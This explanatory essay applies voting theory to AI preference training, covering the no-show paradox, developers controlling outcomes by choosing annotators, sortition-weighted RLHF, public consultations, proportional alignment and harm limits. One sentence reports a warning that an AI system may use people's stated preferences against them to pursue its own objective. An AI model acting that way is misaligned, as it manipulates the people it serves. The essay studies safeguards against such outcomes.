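A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Many theorists think a rule should always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. Copeland's rule, which corresponds to training on majority verdicts, does so. But Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no such rule satisfies reinforcement if there are at least three answers. Their proof used 13 voters. Brandt and colleagues show that eight voters are enough to prove the conflict, and that a rule can satisfy both conditions with seven or fewer.

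Suppose three annotators in a pool of five rank the answers abc (a first, then b, then c) and two rank them bca. Answer a beats each of the others by 3 to 2. In a second pool of six, two annotators give the ranking acb, two give cba and two give bac. These majorities form a cycle, so the developer declares a three-way tie and breaks it alphabetically in favour of a. Both pools choose a, but when they are combined, b beats a by 6 to 5 and c by 7 to 4.

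If option *a* had won all its head-to-head votes in both pools, it would also have won them all in the combined pool, because its majorities would have added up. An auditor of a system trained on majority verdicts should therefore check whether the same option won every head-to-head vote in both pools, instead of only comparing the two winners.

Comparing whole rankings also avoids the conflict. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. If it chooses the same ranking for two pools, it also chooses that ranking for the combined pool, and it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. However, it can violate the participation criterion.

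### Why joining can backfire

In 1983, Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described what they called the no-show paradox, in which a voter can get a better result by not voting. It can arise when the answer with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. Suppose eight annotators rank three answers abc, from best to worst, five rank them bac and four rank them cba. Answer c drops out, and b beats a by 9 to 8. If two more annotators who rank them cba join, b drops out instead, its five votes pass to a, and a beats c by 13 to 6, so the newcomers get their last choice rather than their second.

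Hervé Moulin showed in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988) that if there are at least four candidates and at least 25 voters, no rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists satisfies participation. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered the threshold to 12 voters in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*. They wrote the two conditions as logical statements and used a program to check whether all of them could be true together.

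The resulting proof is short enough to follow by hand. Start with ten voters: two rank the answers abdc, two dcab, three bdca and three cabd. Suppose a rule satisfies both conditions and picks a or b. (If it picks c or d, the same argument works with a and d swapped and b and c swapped.)

1. Add two voters who rank the answers abcd. They can't lose by joining, so the winner is still a or b.
2. Suppose it is a. Remove two of the bdca voters. They rank a last, so a must still win, or they would have gained by staying away. Add an acdb voter, whose favourite is a, and a must still win. But c now beats each of the others by 6 to 5, so the rule should have picked c.
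3. The winner after step 1 must therefore be b. Remove one dcab voter, who ranks b last, and b still wins. Remove two cabd voters, who prefer c and a to b, and the winner must be b or d.
4. If it is b, add two badc voters. Their favourite must still win, but a now beats every other answer. If it is d, remove an abcd voter, who ranks d last, and add three dcba voters, who rank it first. Answer d must still win, but b now beats every other answer.

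With four candidates and at most 11 voters, the program found a rule that meets both conditions, expressed as a list of 1,204,215 cases. With three candidates, a simple rule called maximin meets both conditions for any number of voters. It picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad and breaks ties in a fixed order. Kemeny's rule does worse than most because, with four candidates, it violates participation when there are four or more voters.

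Annotator pools usually have more than 11 members, and OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time. Ge and colleagues' version of Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first when its scores can express every ranking, so it too can give an annotator a worse result for having joined. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) proves a further result for four or more candidates when voters may be indifferent between some of them. Under every rule that always puts a Condorcet winner first, adding a voter who ranks a candidate first can make that candidate lose, and adding one who ranks a candidate last can make that candidate win. These theorems prove that such cases exist, but not how often a developer would meet one.

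### What an auditor can learn from a second pool

An auditor can use reinforcement as a test. Suppose the town's developer has hired only people who own a smartphone, and an auditor recruits a second pool of people who don't. If both pools choose a, reinforcement implies that a also wins in any mixture of copies of the two pools, so the auditor doesn't need to know how many townspeople lack a smartphone. If the pools disagree, the winner depends on that number.

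When two annotator pools agree, their agreement supports the result only for the kinds of people in those pools. For example, the agreement between OpenAI's screened and unscreened contractors is weak evidence about people who never do this kind of work, because both groups came through the same vendors.

Participation matters most to the people whom a developer invites to join. It guarantees that giving their honest judgments won't produce a winner they like less than the one chosen without them. If training satisfies participation, a developer also can't justify excluding someone by saying that they would have got a worse result by taking part.

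Bachmann and colleagues think participation, the requirement that nobody does worse by taking part, is more meaningful for AI systems than anonymity. They warn that a system may use people's stated preferences against them to pursue its own objective. Because perfect compliance is unrealistic, they propose running a system on many inputs with and without each person's preferences and counting how often that person does worse by taking part. In preference training, this would mean training a new reward model for each person left out. An auditor could train fewer models by leaving out groups instead.

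None of these axioms says whom to recruit. A developer could satisfy all three with a pool of its own employees.

### Choosing voters to get a result

If adding or removing annotators can change the winner, a developer could do it on purpose. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987; journal version 1992) studies a chairman who wants a particular candidate to win. The chairman can't change anyone's vote but can register a limited number of new voters, disqualify a limited number of existing ones, or split the voters into two committees that each nominate a candidate for a final vote by everyone.

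All three methods are easy to plan under plurality. Each new voter adds one vote to one candidate, whoever else joins, so the chairman only has to count supporters. The methods are hard to plan under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, because each voter affects every head-to-head contest and the effects of several voters partly cancel out. "Hard" here means NP-complete, which means that no known method can always solve large cases quickly.

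Dividing voters into committees can change which answer wins. Suppose 40 people rank three answers acb, from best to worst, 35 rank them bca and 25 rank them cab. Answer a wins a plurality vote of the whole group. But a chairman who wants c to win can split the group into two committees, putting all 25 of c's supporters in one with 15 of a's and 20 of b's. That committee nominates c and the other nominates a. In the final vote, c beats a by 60 to 40.

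Bartholdi and colleagues assume that the chairman knows everybody's preferences, though they say this may be unrealistic. It is quite realistic for a developer, which already has the annotators' judgments on file. The developer can delete some annotators' judgments, retrain the model and compare the results.

The computational difficulty of choosing which annotators to add is not reliable protection either. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that this difficulty concerns the worst cases among large problems, and that the size that matters is often the number of candidates. With three candidate answers there are only six strict rankings, so a developer just has to work out how many people with each ranking to add.

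With two answers, the problem is trivial. If 44 of 100 annotators prefer a, adding 13 supporters gives it a majority of 57 out of 113, and removing 13 opponents gives it a majority of 44 out of 87. A developer that wants particular results on thousands of prompts has a harder task, because the same 13 people also judge the other prompts. But it could keep all the annotators and discard some of their judgments on each prompt.

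A developer can also reverse a result without meaning to, for example by filtering out inconsistent annotators as Ghafouri and colleagues did. An outsider who sees only the final pool can't easily tell an honest quality check from a deliberate attempt to change the result. The developer could make the difference visible by publishing its rules for removing annotators before it collects any judgments.

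### Good and bad ways to change who counts

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction the manipulator prefers. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask people loaded questions, or group them the way politicians gerrymander districts. Once the design is fixed, others can still keep rivals from taking part, for instance by telling them the wrong date for a vote or, in the extreme case, by killing them.

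Baum's most useful warning for developers is about subtler cases, where several definitions of the public may be ethically defensible. A designer could work out which definition would give the result they want, adopt it and defend it with good arguments. For example, a developer deciding whether its model may guess private facts about people could consult its users, people in its own country or everyone affected, and find a respectable theory to support each choice. He compares the possible outcome to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate.

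Past violence also affects whose values a system learns. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, far more people alive today would hold Indigenous values, which tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations. A system that counts everyone alive today without correcting for this history in effect rewards the side that did the killing. It could also motivate further killing. Baum imagines one country building a powerful AI that will follow the values of all living people, and another country responding by killing the first country's population.

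Baum's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage, so calling something a manipulation doesn't show that it is wrong. A developer can reverse the result by adding 100 infrequent users to the town's original pool or by adding 13 hand-picked supporters to a losing side. Explaining why only the first is acceptable requires a view about who belongs in the pool.

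Baum suggests three tests for whether a manipulation is good: whether an existing collective process supports it, whether it improves the choice of who has standing and how their values are measured and combined, and whether it is good under an independent ethical theory. The tests can disagree. If all living adults have standing, killing some of them makes no difference under the second test, but it may fail the first where the law forbids it and would fail the third under most ethical theories.

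Baum argues that, as with standing, designers can't derive this standard from society's combined values. They could instead build in a theory such as maximising happiness, and use public preferences only where following them wouldn't reduce happiness much. But he accepts that a designer could manipulate that system too.

### When a whole group is missing

Sometimes a developer has no annotators at all from a group and no second pool to ask. It can still work out how much difference the group could make. Let g be the group's share of the population and p the share of everyone else who prefer a. If an unknown share q of the missing group prefer a, total support for a is

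(1 − g)p + gq

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, total support lies between (1 − g)p and (1 − g)p + g. Suppose p is 0.65. The last column gives the range of score gaps that a reward model could learn from the whole population.

| Missing share, g | Total support for a | Is a majority certain? | Score gap, r(a) − r(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.5% to 68.5% | Yes | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 52% to 72% | Yes | 0.08 to 0.94 |
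| 0.25 | 48.75% to 73.75% | No | −0.05 to 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 32.5% to 82.5% | No | −0.73 to 1.55 |

Here g is the missing group's share of the population, and p is the share of everyone else who prefers a. A majority for a is certain when (1 − g)p is more than one half, which means that g must be less than 1 − 1/(2p). This limit is about 0.23 when p = 0.65, and only 0.5 even if everyone outside the missing group prefers a. A unanimous consultation of chatbot users therefore couldn't establish majority support if users were a third of the population. The range of possible support for a always has width g, so hiring more people from the groups already in the pool doesn't narrow it.

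A developer can also use the calculation to see how much it needs to find out about the missing group. When g is 0.25, a loses its majority only if fewer than 5% of that group prefer it. A small survey might be enough to rule this out. If the true figure were 5%, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that at least five of 20 randomly chosen members would prefer a.

These figures treat p as known, but a developer normally estimates it from a sample. At g = 0.20, a majority for a is certain only if p is above 0.625. If 65% of the sample prefer a, the developer needs about 1,400 randomly chosen annotators before the 95% margin of error excludes values of 0.625 or below. If the pool doesn't represent the people outside the missing group, the estimate could be off by more than that margin, however large the pool is.

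The range weights everyone equally, so it can't show whether the missing people have more at stake than the others. Calculating it also requires a figure for g. A census can provide one for people without smartphones, but nobody knows how many people will be born in the next thousand years. If those future people count and greatly outnumber the living, g is close to 1 and almost any level of support is possible.

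## What representative panels, reweighting and harm limits repair

Of the 100 annotators in the town, 80 are frequent users, but frequent users make up only 40% of the people the model affects. The developer could recruit a better-balanced pool, but it would be cheaper to keep everyone and count some people's judgments more than others'.

### Reweighting the pool

To reweight a pool, the developer gives each annotator a weight equal to their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. If the target is everyone affected, each frequent user gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each of the other annotators gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. In the original pool, 64 frequent users and four others preferred the finished letter of complaint (a) to a question about what the driver did (b). Their weighted votes add up to 64 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 = 44 out of 100, which matches the 44% support in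 the whole town. Because this is less than half, the reward model now puts b first.

Reweighting makes the count less precise. Twenty people now carry 60% of the weight, so the effective number of voters falls from 100 to 50. Even if the developer had drawn the 80 and the 20 at random from their groups, the weighted count would still rank *a* first about one time in seven.

Suppose the developer wants to represent its users instead. About 533 townspeople use the model at all, so the 400 frequent users are 75% of them. Assume the occasional users think like the rest of the town.

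| Target population | Weight of a frequent user | Weight of any other annotator | Support for a | Score gap, r(a) − r(b) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pool as recruited) | 1 | 1 | 68% | 0.75 | 100 |
| Users | 0.94 | 1.25 | 65% | 0.62 | 98 |
| Everyone affected | 0.5 | 3 | 44% | −0.24 | 50 |

Both corrections are statistically sound because each correctly estimates opinion in its own target population. But they rank different answers first, and the developer can't determine which population to target by collecting more data about the annotators. A developer that reports only that it weighted its data "to be representative" omits its choice of target population, which determined the result.

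Reweighting can't correct for a group that has no members in the pool. If the pool had no infrequent users, calculating their weight would mean dividing 0.6 by zero, so the developer would be left with the range of possible totals from the missing-group calculation.

Reweighting also assumes that the people in the pool resemble the people they represent. The 20 infrequent users joined through the developer's app, so they may like finished letters more than their neighbours do. If 45% of them preferred a, instead of 20%, weighted support for a would be 59% and the model would again put a first. That difference would raise weighted support by 15 percentage points but unweighted support by only five, because reweighting counts each of these annotators three times.

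### Lotteries with quotas

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who discuss a public question, face a similar problem. They choose panels by lottery, a method called sortition. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom typically 2–5% respond. Some groups, including graduates, volunteer more often than average, so the organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw a panel of volunteers that meets every quota.

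Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for ten places, and the quotas give each group five. A graduate has a 1 in 16 chance of a place and a non-graduate has a 1 in 4 chance.

When a panel has to meet many overlapping quotas, some volunteers may have almost no chance of being selected. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, used to fill places one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. In one pool of 1,727 volunteers, the average chance of selection was 6.4%, but this method gave at least one person a chance of 0.03% or less. People with very low chances tended to have many traits that were over-represented among the volunteers.

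Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, chooses among lotteries over complete panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance of being selected as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. There are too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few and adds more until no addition would make the lottery fairer. In the pool of 1,727, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Across ten real pools, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what everyone would have had without quotas.

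Quotas can miss people who belong to two groups at once. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee places for young women. A panel of 20 could have ten women and ten people under 35 but no women under 35.

Volunteers also report their own traits, so they may lie to improve their chances of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes LEXIMIN's vulnerability to such lies to its focus on raising low chances without limiting high ones. Someone who falsely claims a rare combination of traits might be almost certain to get a place.

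*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing panels as randomly as the quotas allow. If the organisers impose only quotas, this makes every permitted panel equally likely.

The choice of lottery affects anonymity before the draw. The earlier result on anonymity required every pool with Ana but not Omar to have an equally likely counterpart with Omar in her place. Quotas can rule out that counterpart if the two have different traits. If they have the same traits, a lottery that gives every permitted panel the same chance makes the counterpart equally likely. LEXIMIN gives them equal chances of a place, but it may seat them with different people, so swapping their preferences could still change the probability of each outcome.

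All these lotteries choose among volunteers, so people who ignore the invitation cannot be selected. The organisers have to hope that volunteers with similar traits think like the people who didn't respond.

### A panel of annotators

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied LEXIMIN to preference training. They used PRISM, the dataset that links judgments to annotators' backgrounds, with US adults as the target population. Their quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age required each category's share of the panel to be within 10% of its share of the target population. A group that made up 50% of the population, for example, had to fill 45–55% of the places. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 of the 1,394 available annotators.

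The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For annotator i, let Lᵢ be the average training loss over all of i's comparisons. The "hard panel" method draws one panel and discards everyone else's judgments:

L(hard) = (1/145) × the sum of Lᵢ over the 145 panel members

The "soft panel" method keeps all 1,394 annotators and weights each by πᵢ, their chance of being on the panel:

L(soft) = (1/145) × the sum of πᵢLᵢ over all annotators

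Both formulas first average each person's comparisons, so an annotator who judged 1,000 pairs counts no more than an equally weighted one who judged ten. The probabilities πᵢ sum to 145, the number of places. Over many draws, annotator i's loss enters the hard formula a fraction πᵢ of the time, so the average hard loss equals the soft loss.

However, the trained models need not match on average. Suppose two panels are equally likely, and one splits 90–10 on a pair of answers while the other splits 50–50. The score gaps are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. Soft weighting combines the judgments first, giving a 70–30 split and a gap of 0.85.

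Sana and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. To test whether the panels brought the models closer to American values, they used 75 principles drawn from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, then ranked five models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions. It ranked every set of answers five times. The scores below are for the largest model. A first-place answer earned four points and a last-place answer earned none.

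| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes. In direct comparisons at the largest size, the hard-panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, and the soft-panel model beat it 52.0%.

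This is some of the best evidence so far that a developer can change a finished model by changing whose judgments it uses. But the pools judged different conversations, so this evidence, like earlier work, doesn't come from comparing two pools on the same prompts and answers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from demographics. The hard and soft methods aim at the same mix of people, so that mix can't explain why the hard panel did so much better. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one, and their error bars reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings, not variation between panels. Training on the smaller datasets also changed the models' parameters more. When the researchers shortened that training to compensate, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps between them shrank a little. A panel of 145 annotators drawn without quotas would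 have been a useful control, but the researchers didn't train a model on one.

Some of the soft method's small gain may also have come from limiting the influence of annotators who contributed many comparisons. The method gave every annotator's comparisons a fixed total weight, whereas the unweighted model used all the pairs.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 annotators took part from the United States, while 27 were in the UK and 62 were elsewhere. A married Protestant in Leeds could fill a place meant for someone with the same traits in Ohio. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise, because restricting the panel to Americans would have left fewer people to choose from.

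How much this matters depends on the annotators' role. If the developer wants evidence about American opinion, people elsewhere can help as long as the seven traits predict their views well. Including them is harder to justify if the panel is supposed to have authority, which Coyne reserves for a random or representative selection of the public. Americans could reasonably object that the annotator in Leeds had taken a place reserved for one of them, even if that annotator voted exactly as an American would have.

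### Whom public consultations represent

The 75 principles came from a 2023 consultation in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They sought a sample that roughly matched US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on proposed rules through Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, and could add their own. Sana and colleagues count 1,127 statements from participants and 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per participant.

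Anthropic found that the resulting constitution shared about half its values with the one its own staff had written for Claude. It then trained a new model on the public version to study the effect (*Collective Constitutional AI*). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic training, but says it involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern the model. Minorities can therefore still be outvoted when the panel matches the population.

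*Collective alignment* (2025) instead says OpenAI needs systems that reflect the values of all the people it serves. For its consultation, the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

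Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | US adults | The people OpenAI serves |
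| Participants | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Location | United States | 19 countries, about a third in the US |
| Task | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank answers and explain the rankings |
| Use of the results | Training a separate model | Changing the rules for OpenAI's models, after internal review |

The two targets would treat the five people from the earlier example differently. Anthropic's covers the job applicant in Ohio even if she has never used a chatbot, but excludes the subscriber in Mumbai. OpenAI's covers the subscriber, but covers the applicant only if serving people includes making decisions about them. Anthropic's target excludes the nanny in Madrid, and OpenAI's probably does too. A developer that switched from Anthropic's target to OpenAI's would start covering foreign users and might stop covering Americans who don't use its product.

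The participants' locations alone don't show which population OpenAI represented. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so weighting the survey to match the world would give each American participant a weight of about 0.12. OpenAI doesn't claim to have represented the world and acknowledges that requiring English introduced selection bias.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published criteria that the same participants had written or rated for each prompt. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10, so the data also shows how strongly they felt about it. The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria. They warn that the shorter list often reflects the group's dominant views, and that other populations would produce different scores.

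The criteria predicted preferences moderately well. When Hitzig and colleagues tested them on new answers, both the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore apply to some extent beyond the people who wrote them, though the new participants had also chosen to take part in online research.

Both consultations informed the companies without binding them, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. A better sample would make the participants' evidence more accurate but would not give them the final decision.

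### Answers in proportion to opinion

Even with a perfectly representative pool, standard training can ignore a large minority. In the reweighted town, b leads by 56% to 44%, but a developer that trains the model hard to maximize its score will get one that almost always chooses b. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that gives each answer roughly as often as people rank it first.

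The axiom of population-proportional alignment requires that if a share w of people rank an answer first, the model gives that answer with a probability of at least αw, where α is between 0 and 1 and can depend on the profile. At α = 1, the probabilities match the shares exactly.

A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its rankings. Under Kim and colleagues' method, a group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, so a group of 20% could reach at most 60%. The method also satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes the model less likely to give it.

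The method has to estimate how many people rank each answer first, because pairwise comparisons don't always show this. Anyone who ranks x first prefers it in every comparison, so the share who rank it first can't exceed its lowest share in any comparison. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to that limit. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three answers xyz, from best to worst, 35% rank them yxz and 25% rank them zxy.

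| Answer | Ranked first by | Worst head-to-head result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40% | 65% | 65/125 = 52% |
| y | 35% | 35% | 35/125 = 28% |
| z | 25% | 25% | 25/125 = 20% |

Here α is 0.8, because y and z each get 80% of their exact share. With only two answers, there is only one result to take as the worst, so the probabilities are exactly proportional.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be proportional and also always choose the Condorcet winner. They tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training's choice beat a randomly selected film 78% of the time, but standard training gave at least one group's favourite zero probability. The proportional method's choice won 60% of the time, with α at 0.49. A setting in the method lets a developer choose a point between the two.

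In this work, the "population" is the people who made the comparisons. With the town's original pool, the model would write a finished letter 68% of the time, in proportion to the annotators' opinions. To get 44%, the developer would still have to reweight the pool to match everyone affected.

Proportional answers suit matters of taste, such as whether a poem should rhyme, but they are a poor way to decide whether a model may help someone stalk a former partner. If 5% of annotators gave their top ranking to the answer that helps the stalker, the axiom would require the model to produce that answer some of the time.

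### Limits on harm

The driver cares less about how many people share his view than about what the letter does to him. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a way to calculate and limit that effect. They describe each person by a list of numbers, θ, for how much the person values each feature of an answer. A second list, ψ, describes the model's impact, meaning how far its choices lean towards each feature compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the product of the two lists, multiplied feature by feature and added up:

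welfare = θ₁ψ₁ + θ₂ψ₂ + …

Suppose the model must choose between a finished letter and a question in half of the requests, and between naming the driver and giving his staff number in the other half. Nine customers each value a finished letter at 1 and a name at 0.5, while the driver values the letter at −6 and the name at −4. If the model always picks the letter, its lean on those requests is 1 − ½ = ½. Those requests are half of the total, so ψ₁ is ½ × ½ = ¼. Similarly, ψ₂ is ¼ if the model always names the driver and −¼ if it always gives his number.

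| Behaviour | Each customer | Driver | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished letter, driver named | 0.375 | −2.5 | 0.875 |
| Finished letter, staff number | 0.125 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

A developer that maximised the total would have the model name the driver. If the developer first required that nobody lose more than 0.5, the best remaining choice would be to have the model give the staff number. Customers would still get finished letters, because making the model ask questions would make them lose more for each unit of relief to the driver than giving the staff number would.

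A limit like this has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here the developer could get the same behaviour by counting the driver as 1.3 people. But the limit covers all ten people, so if the driver swapped preferences with a customer, it would protect that customer instead and the model would still give the staff number. A limit that applies equally to everyone therefore satisfies anonymity, which a limit protecting only the driver would violate.

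Wojtowicz and colleagues tested harm limits on preferences estimated for 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Some annotators did worse than they would have with random answers, both under standard training and under a model that maximised total welfare. Limiting how much any annotator could lose removed losses beyond the chosen level but reduced average welfare, and stricter limits reduced it further. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

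They also suggest a version based on "public spirit", in which people accept a loss if others gain enough. At its middle setting, nobody may lose more than the average person gains. Another constraint limits how much everybody else may lose from including one person, by reducing that person's weight. In the town, that person might be the driver, so a developer that adopted this constraint could undo the protection it had just given him.

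Harm limits could protect people who have no vote, because the formula requires a person's preferences but doesn't require the person to be an annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated these preferences from each annotator's own choices, which a developer doesn't have for the driver. If the developer wrongly assumed that he was indifferent, the formula would show no loss for him, and the limit wouldn't protect him. If he would rather be named, a limit based on the preferences in the table would protect him from the outcome he prefers.

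The developer could interview drivers, but it would have to convert their answers into numbers comparable with the customers'. Drivers would also have a reason to exaggerate, because reporting a larger loss would bring them more protection. The developer would have to guess the numbers for people not yet born.

The protection a harm limit gives also depends on the baseline. A limit of zero means that nobody does worse than they would with a model that answers at random. But a random model would still name the driver in half the letters where the choice arose, so he might have been better off if the chatbot had never existed.

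A developer could simplify the task by setting one harm limit for drivers as a group, based on their combined preferences, but this could hide serious harm to one driver. If 50 drivers each gained 0.2 and another lost 5, the group would still gain 5 overall, so the limit would not protect the driver who lost.
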